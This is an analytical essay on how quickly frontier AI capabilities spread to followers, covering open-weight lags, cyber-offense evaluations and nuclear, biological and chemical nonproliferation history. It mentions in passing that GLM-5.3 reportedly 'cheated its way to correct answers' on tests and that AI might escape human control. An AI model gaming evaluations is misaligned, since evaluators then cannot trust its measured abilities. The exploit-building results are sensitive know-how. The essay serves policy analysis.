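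Skilled AI developers work in many countries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists language models from developers in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates, among others. The number of people who could run a frontier training project is less certain. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that training with very large amounts of compute is a difficult engineering task, so buying the chips doesn't guarantee a good model.

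Much of the text that developers train on comes from the public web. Leading developers probably have an advantage in private data, because they have more business customers and see how people use their products. Newer models also need more data relative to their size. In open-weight models, training data per active parameter (a weight the model uses at each step) has grown about threefold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

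Few organisations have frontier-scale compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It estimates, more speculatively, that two models from mid-2025 took far more: OpenAI's GPT-5 took 11 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as many. Kimi K2.5 still scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index of general capability, and slightly lower than GPT-5.

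Developers keep the weights of the most capable models to themselves, but anyone can download the weights of models that are only somewhat less capable. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, which performs close to a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners on some hacking tests. Nobody can recall released weights once people have copied them. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

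Far more people can therefore run a near-frontier model than can build one. The supply of free weights depends on a handful of companies, whose policies could change. Meta released its Llama 4 models openly in 2025, but its Muse Spark model, from April 2026, is available only through Meta's own servers, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. If such companies kept all their best models closed, many people who can now obtain near-frontier weights would have to steal them or wait for someone else to release a similar model.

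### How followers save time

Followers can build on the leaders' work as well as doing their own. A plausible ranking of what speeds them up, from the largest effect to the smallest, is:

1. the theft, leak or deliberate release of trained models and training code;
2. distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires much of the other's ability;
3. cheaper compute;
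4. growing stores of data, some of them cheap or public;
5. experimental details in papers and blog posts;
6. conversations and rumours at conferences and parties;
7. experts who move from one developer to another.

The order of this list is a judgement. Strict secrecy at the leading laboratories could weaken most of these effects, but it would not affect the price of compute. AI systems that help with AI research may eventually matter more than anything on the list.

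A follower can distill a leader's model without access to its weights. The follower sends the model many questions and tasks through the interface that paying customers use, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The leader may have needed a lot of trial and error to get a model that solves a hard problem in the right steps, but the follower only has to teach its model to reproduce the steps it sees in the answers.

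Distillation is a good way to shorten the catch-up lag, but a follower can copy only what shows in the leading model's outputs. The leader can hide the model's intermediate reasoning or block suspicious accounts. Copying outputs also doesn't reveal how the leader will build its next model, so a developer that relied on distillation alone would tend to stay behind the leader.

### Why cheaper training helps both leaders and followers

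Pilz and colleagues model what happens as training gets cheaper. If a developer spends *i* dollars on compute, the price of hardware determines how many operations it can buy, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The quality of its algorithms determines how well the resulting model performs, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). So performance depends on spending as follows:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum of money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

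Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today and that costs fall tenfold every two years. In four years, a small group with $1 million can train such a model. By then, a leading company that spends $1 billion can train a much better one, which would cost $100 billion to train today. The small group has reached a level that the leader passed long ago, and the leader still has a thousand times the budget.

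The leader's advantage protects against some dangers more than others. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous just because a better model exists elsewhere. The better model helps only if somebody can use it to protect people. Pilz and colleagues consider this more promising for software security than for biotechnology.

The leader can also lose its advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them by almost nothing. Some dangerous abilities may also reach a point where extra skill adds little to the harm. But in direct competition even a small lead can be valuable. For example, a slightly better model for trading shares may earn most of the profit.

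Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead in practice, partly because these investors have increased their spending faster than everyone else and develop methods they don't share.

### How fast the cost falls

Pilz and colleagues collect several older measurements of falling training costs. Training a program to classify images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million in computing time in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If these rates had been steady, costs would have fallen by a factor of 3.8 a year in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

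Longer trends give a similar figure. The computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet task every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 3.6 a year.

If the cost of a training run falls by a factor of *r* each year, a thousandfold drop, from $1 billion to $1 million, would take ln 1,000 / ln *r* years.

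| Yearly factor, *r* | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 1.7 years |

On the figures from Pilz and colleagues, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget is between five and six years behind. The three faster rates are assumptions, included to show how much the lag depends on the rate. At a factor of 3 a year, the same actor is more than six years behind, which is enough time to negotiate a treaty or rebuild a good deal of infrastructure. At a factor of 60, the lag is less than two years.

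Comparing rival developers can make the rate look even higher. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 used about an eighth of the estimated training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, and matched its overall score. If the compute needed fell eightfold every three months, it would fall about 4,000-fold in a year, which is not credible. DeepSeek may already have been more efficient than Anthropic, or may have learned from other developers' work, and the compute figure for Claude is only an estimate. Such comparisons show how little compute a good follower may need to match a leader, but they are a poor guide to how fast the compute needed falls for everyone.

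In 2024 the defence analyst Paul Scharre projected that each new frontier would cost more to reach, while the cost of matching any given level of capability would then fall quickly. Both projections have held up so far. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 in July 2025 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of its compute. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by a factor of almost three a year, and cheaper chips lowered the cost further.

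### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured catch-up lag is between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures it for cyber attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. Another independent comparison uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that are not publicly available.

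| Measurement | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, general | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
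| 17 benchmarks, private ones | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

For the 2026 general figure, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then counted the days back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results. The standard is generous because an open model needed to score higher in only 5% of them to count as having caught up. If its central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

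AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The main long test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

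AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a Moonshot model from July and suggested that they had not yet done so. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its own choice on the target. The strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

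GLM-5.3 came out the following month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in how people see open-weight models. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

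### Why the figures differ

Different measures give quite different lags for GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Chrome test puts it about four months behind, because Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, while Barry's broader index gives six to seven months. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this followed a progression that Irregular had first seen in a closed model from December 2025, eight months earlier. A developer can catch up on one skill while still well behind on others, so the lag for AI in general may be a poor guide to the lag in the particular skill that makes a system dangerous.

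Public benchmarks probably make followers look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to published questions and the answers may end up in the training data. This would explain why the lag on private benchmarks is almost twice as long as on public ones. But private benchmarks can exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had partial access to supposedly private questions. The estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be too high.

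A model can do well on a test from memory, even if nobody has tuned it for that test. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The company had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the finding casts more doubt on absolute scores than on the comparison between open and closed models.

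The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so it is a mistake to apply one fixed set to all past models. Once the leaders score close to 100%, their scores have almost no room to rise, and the followers seem to catch up. On a new and very hard test, every model scores low, which can hide a real difference.

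All these measurements show how long an open-weight model took to reach a level that closed models had already reached, so they leave out leads that nobody has yet closed. When Kimi K3 appeared, no open model had matched the jump of April 2026, so the length of that lead was still unknown. The lag also varies widely around its average. DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4 with an open-weight model, yet Epoch AI rated Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model as briefly level with the best closed model in 2024.

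The evidence on whether the lag is growing is mixed. Epoch's estimate rose from 3.5 months to four, but the earlier figure had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and came from a slightly different method. The 17-benchmark comparison suggests that the lag has grown since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks. In cyber, the lag shrank between AISI's two estimates, but the second rests on only two open models. The safest reading is that open models have usually matched a frontier capability within four to ten months of its release in a closed model.

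The leaders' advantage may be larger than these studies show, because they date a capability from its release. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. This makes little difference to someone who wants to misuse AI, because the danger comes when the weights become available. But it matters a great deal in a race between laboratories, since rivals may be further apart than their products suggest.

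### The case that only the frontier matters

If the leaders always have the most capable systems, perhaps the followers can be ignored. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the largest investors, and very few organisations can pay for a frontier training run. An AI system that could escape human control would probably be among the most capable, so its makers would be among those few organisations. One of Bergal's readers expected the first AGI to change the world quickly, for better or worse, in which case whatever the followers built a year later would hardly matter.

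This is a good reason to start with the frontier. Pilz and colleagues agree that oversight of the largest investors would address the most severe risks, but they qualify this with "at least for a time". The high cost of training a frontier model doesn't stop a follower from training a model that matches a slightly older one for much less, or a malicious user from downloading such a model for free. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

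AI-assisted research could greatly increase the leaders' advantage. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

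According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. The tasks had clear right answers, and AI may improve faster at such tasks than at messier work. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion, and the redactions make its reasoning hard to check.

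If the estimate is right and followers do not speed up at all, a faster leader gains time to prepare but does not delay the spread of a capability. For example, at the old pace, a leader might reach a capability in 24 months and the followers in 28. If the leader doubles its pace, it gets there in 12 months, and the followers still arrive in month 28. The lag grows from four months to 16, which gives the leader an extra year to understand the danger and prepare for it.

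The followers would probably speed up too. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the programming work that made Anthropic's models a commercial success, and a laboratory can use such models for its own research. Followers could also distil the leader's newer models as soon as they went on sale. If any good model is enough to accelerate research, everyone speeds up and the capability spreads sooner. The lead widens only if the speed-up requires the very best model or enormous amounts of compute for experiments. We can't tell which is the case from METR's study of a single leading company.

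## Has the spread of dangerous know-how been contained before?

Governments have tried before to control technologies whose basic principles were already public. We can compare those attempts with AI by asking how many people had the knowledge, what else they needed, whether others could detect cheating, how much they wanted the technology, and what happened. Efforts to control nuclear weapons have the longest record.

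### Forecasts of 25 nuclear powers

In October 1960, as a candidate for US president, John F. Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to a collection of his remarks from the Carnegie Endowment (2003). In March 1963, as president, he feared that the number of nuclear powers would grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, also quotes him as saying that 15, 20 or 25 were possible in the 1970s. The actual number has grown from four to nine, according to Duck of Minerva (2012), a blog on world politics. The five additions are China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

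Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the 1963 forecast to a secret study by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary. McNamara thought eight more states might get nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, although South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. The study estimated how soon various countries could test a bomb and how much they wanted one. It put Canada one or two years from a test but rated its motivation "very low", and Canada never built a bomb. Pakistan and North Korea don't appear in the study's table of countries.

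Technical ability was a poor predictor of which countries would build a bomb. In 1985 American intelligence analysts concluded that the incentives to acquire nuclear weapons had been weaker than people once thought, and that over the previous decade the drawbacks had mostly grown and the expected benefits had shrunk.

Some of that change came from nonproliferation, meaning policy that keeps a dangerous capability from reaching more actors. In 1965 the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation called for formal agreements, pressure on individual countries and restraint by the United States itself. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Suppliers could also refuse to help,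 as the Soviet Union and China did when Egypt asked them for nuclear arms in the 1960s.

It is hard to tell how much difference these efforts made. In January 1966, before the treaty existed, American intelligence already expected only India to start a weapons programme within the next several years. Comparing the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons with a forecast of 25 therefore exaggerates what the treaty achieved.

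### Three physicists design a bomb

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to design one. Analysts called whichever country might get the bomb next the "Nth country". The laboratory's own *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) says the experiment was meant to test whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

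The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They had to submit all their questions to a supervising committee in writing, so that no expert could give them a hint by looking surprised. The committee stood in for the support groups that would run experiments and some of the calculations in a real programme.

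The physicists chose to design the harder of the two known types of fission bomb, partly because they found it more interesting. They finished the design in December 1966, after three person-years of work over two and a half years. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that it was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the bomb. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

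Nobody built the bomb. Two of the laboratory's weapons physicists wrote a critique of the design, and the experiment ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned the verdict only after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled being told that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design could not keep nuclear weapons from spreading. It is weaker evidence about small groups without scientific training, because the three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who edited the report, suggested that they could not. But the test was harder than a real programme in one way, because the physicists could not discuss their ideas with experienced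 colleagues.

### Why fissile material was the chokepoint

Designing a bomb was cheap compared with producing the plutonium for it. The laboratory estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction, the most significant barrier to proliferation.

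This makes fissile material a chokepoint, an input that is scarce, is hard to replace and has few suppliers, so controlling it controls the activity that depends on it. Unlike know-how, fissile material can't be copied. Producing it takes reactors or enrichment plants, and inspectors can compare the amount a plant should have produced with the amount in storage.

Iraq's failure shows how well a chokepoint can work even against a rich and determined state. Its programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and specialised equipment from companies in Germany, the United States and elsewhere. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, a more difficult route, and by 1991 it still had no bomb. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Iraq relied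 on an enrichment machine from the American wartime project. The United States had run such machines for a year to get enough uranium for only one bomb.

But Iraq also shows that outsiders can miss a great deal. It had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but inspectors learned the true scale of its programme only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

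Some of the skill needed to make a nuclear bomb may never have been written down. In 1995 the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that weapons design depends on "tacit knowledge", which people acquire through practice and pass on in person. Few people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could explain how they do it. If weapons designers retired without training successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost when they died, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft even with the textbooks. Mackenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in this sense be "uninvented".

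A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) presents three kinds of evidence. The first is how badly the designers of the first atomic bombs underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many working on engineering problems that physicists had expected to be easy.

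The second is what designers said about their own work. Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories, including computing experts. The designers among them insisted that even the best computer simulations could not replace the judgement they had developed by working with experienced colleagues and watching tests. Dennis reports that American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

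The third is how slowly other countries followed. The dates MacKenzie gives, some of them approximate, show that later programmes took longer than the first. If written knowledge were enough, they should have been quicker.

| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
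| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists tried to make a copy but still had to repeat most of the experiments and calculations. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory when they came home. The British also tried to copy the American bomb, but they ran into repeated practical problems and ended up with a different design.

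There are several good objections, and MacKenzie raises most of them. Every country in the table had to produce its own fissile material as well as design a weapon, so the dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken. Some governments were in less of a hurry or had less money. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error than crude ones. Many of them also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which would have made their experience harder to pass on. The first tests by other countries also seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the necessary skills were hard to learn without a teacher.

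Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, was the one programme that didn't need to make its own fissile material, and it gives mixed evidence. Its staff also had access to the records from Los Alamos, but their first two tests, in 1953, failed. They had deliberately tried something new, so the failures don't show that they couldn't have copied a proven design.

Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once required a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that any laboratory can buy. Some relevant skills also survive outside weapons programmes, such as in the nuclear power industry. Perhaps most important, nobody is likely to forget that nuclear weapons are possible, which was the great uncertainty for the people who built the first one.

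For these reasons, Dennis's conclusion seems sounder than the claim that weapons can be uninvented. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the institutions and supplies of material that support the weapons and changing how people think about them.

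### The Khan network and North Korea

Nonproliferation failed in Pakistan and North Korea. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. China reportedly also gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Even so, Pakistan took several years to master the design, according to an American official whom MacKenzie cites.

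Khan's network then sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This was a more serious threat than the sale of bomb designs, because it gave buyers a way round the chokepoint. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than older kinds of enrichment plant. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Dennis doubts that anybody in Libya could have used the complete weapons factory that Khan had apparently promised.

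North Korea joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspections therefore gave other countries evidence of cheating 14 years before the test. Sanctions and negotiations did not stop North Korea, and no country was willing to attack it because its artillery could have done terrible damage to Seoul.

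### Biological weapons

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. The knowledge comes from ordinary microbiology, and the equipment also makes vaccines and medicines. A pathogen can be grown from a tiny seed stock.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States suspected a violation much earlier but could not prove it.

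The convention may have discouraged other countries, though most of them had little interest in weapons that are unpredictable and could infect their own side. But it failed to stop a state that wanted them, and for about two decades the public had no conclusive proof of that failure.

The record of small groups is more reassuring. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult Nielsen uses as an example, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo, but the strain was close to one used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have become seriously ill. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin also failed. The cult did kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but with sarin, a chemical weapon. Its failures with biological weapons fit the argument about tacit knowledge, since its members had access to the literature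 but lacked the practical judgement they needed.

That barrier may be getting lower. In 2017 the public learned that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had made live horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The work cost about $100,000 and took roughly half a year. The researchers were experienced virologists, so this doesn't show that amateurs could do the same. But smallpox had survived only in two official collections since the early 1980s, and guarding them was supposed to keep anyone else from getting the virus. The horsepox work weakened that assurance because the genetic sequence of smallpox is public.

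### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Their descendants could inherit the changes. He had used CRISPR, a gene-editing method that researchers had described six years earlier and that laboratories worldwide knew how to use. Beyond that knowledge, he needed little more than a fertility clinic and willing parents.

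Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, largely because it exposed the children to unknown risks without a medical need. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China then made such work a specific crime. About 75 countries had banned heritable editing by 2020. A Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans for more edited babies in 2019 but did not carry them out. A third child was born from He's project, but no other births of edited babies became public in the next several years.

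Embryo editing is an encouraging example of restraint without a physical chokepoint, but there was little temptation to break the rule. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. A scientist who breaks the rule can become famous only by announcing it, which risks prison. However, secret cases may have gone unnoticed. Demand may also grow, since several American start-ups said in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing.

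### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable and widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every large chemical company knew how to make them. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica.

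At first the protocol required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. Industry then found substitutes faster and more cheaply than many people had expected. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Some electronics firms saved money by changing how they cleaned their circuit boards. Governments tightened the targets several times, restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, and paid for poorer countries to switch. Every member state of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol originally set out to eliminate.

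Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Air measurements showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Even though the violators could hide their factories, anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air.

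### Features that went with containment

This table compares the cases. Five examples cannot prove what makes containment work, particularly as several favourable conditions often occurred together.

| Case | Who had the knowledge | What else it took | Could others see cheating? | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Physicists in many countries | Scarce material, large plants, skilled teams | Often, but sometimes late | Strong in a few states | Nine nuclear powers |
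| State biological weapons | Many microbiologists | Ordinary laboratories and a large staff | Rarely | Weak in most states, strong in the Soviet Union | Largest programme grew under the ban |
| Biological terrorism | Anyone who could follow the literature | Practical skill and a pathogen | Rarely | Very rare | Aum failed; the skill barrier may be falling |
| Heritable genome editing | Laboratories worldwide | A clinic and willing parents | Mainly if someone announced it | Weak | One known project |
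| Ozone-depleting chemicals | The chemical industry | Chemical plants | Yes, by measuring the air | Strong until substitutes appeared | About 99% phased out |

The underlying science was widely available in every case, so its availability does not explain why some attempts at containment worked better than others. Low demand seems to matter most, and it helps explain why Canada never built a bomb and why few people have tried to edit babies' genes. Where demand was strong, containment needed a scarce input or a cheap substitute. Being able to detect cheating helped only when somebody was able and willing to respond. China was in the case of CFC-11, but nobody was in the case of North Korea's nuclear program.

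### How well does this carry over to AI?

AI has one of the favourable features. Training a frontier model still takes large numbers of specialised chips and big data centres that use a lot of electricity, so the chips might serve as a chokepoint, as fissile material did. But inspectors can identify plutonium by measuring it, whereas when they find a data centre they don't automatically know what its chips are computing.

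The comparison with nuclear weapons becomes much weaker once a model has been trained. A country that gives away plutonium has less left, but someone who shares a model's weights still has them and can share them again. The Soviet Union still had to build a bomb from the information Fuchs gave it, whereas someone who copies a model's weights gets a working model. They also need little of the tacit knowledge needed for training, because running a model takes far less skill than training one.

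AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, and China 19 years after. Open-weight models have usually followed closed ones within four to ten months. McNamara worried that nuclear weapons might become two to five times cheaper over a period of years. Measurements that Pilz and colleagues collected suggest that AI training costs have fallen more than threefold every year.

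AI also differs from nuclear weapons in demand. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing anything their citizens used, but companies and governments want the most capable AI for thousands of ordinary purposes. CFCs were also valuable, and the ozone agreement worked because substitutes let people keep their refrigerators. The closest equivalent for AI would be a very low "safety tax", meaning that making AI safe would add little expense and sacrifice little capability. That would not deter people who want to use AI to do harm.

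Some people reject the nuclear comparison altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that nonproliferation will be hard to enforce as capable models become cheaper to build. They also think nonproliferation would create single points of failure, because society would depend on a few gatekeepers instead of preparing for the technology to spread. Other critics object that AI, unlike a bomb, has many uses, so treating it like a weapon would sacrifice its benefits and concentrate power in the few companies or states allowed to build it.

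These are strong reasons not to copy the Nonproliferation Treaty for AI in general, but weaker reasons to reject controls on the largest training runs. Those runs share the features that made nuclear material controllable, and controls on them would affect very few organisations. Critics and supporters of such controls also disagree about how dangerous the systems will be, which the history of nuclear weapons can't settle.

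The comparison may even be too optimistic, because limiting the bomb to nine countries counts as a success only if those nine can keep it without causing a catastrophe. If each of nine actors independently had a 1% chance per year of causing an AI catastrophe, the combined risk would be 8.6% a year, compared with 22% for 25 actors. Even with that large reduction, the nine would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years if nothing else changed.

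## Can restricting chips and model weights hold back the spread?

Most of what a newcomer needs to build powerful AI is information, which anyone can copy for almost nothing. But chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models.

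Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres in the largest class, those above roughly 100 megawatts. An owner could hide such a facility underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

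Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas nobody has a good measure of the talent in a research team. And only a few companies control the key steps in making advanced chips.

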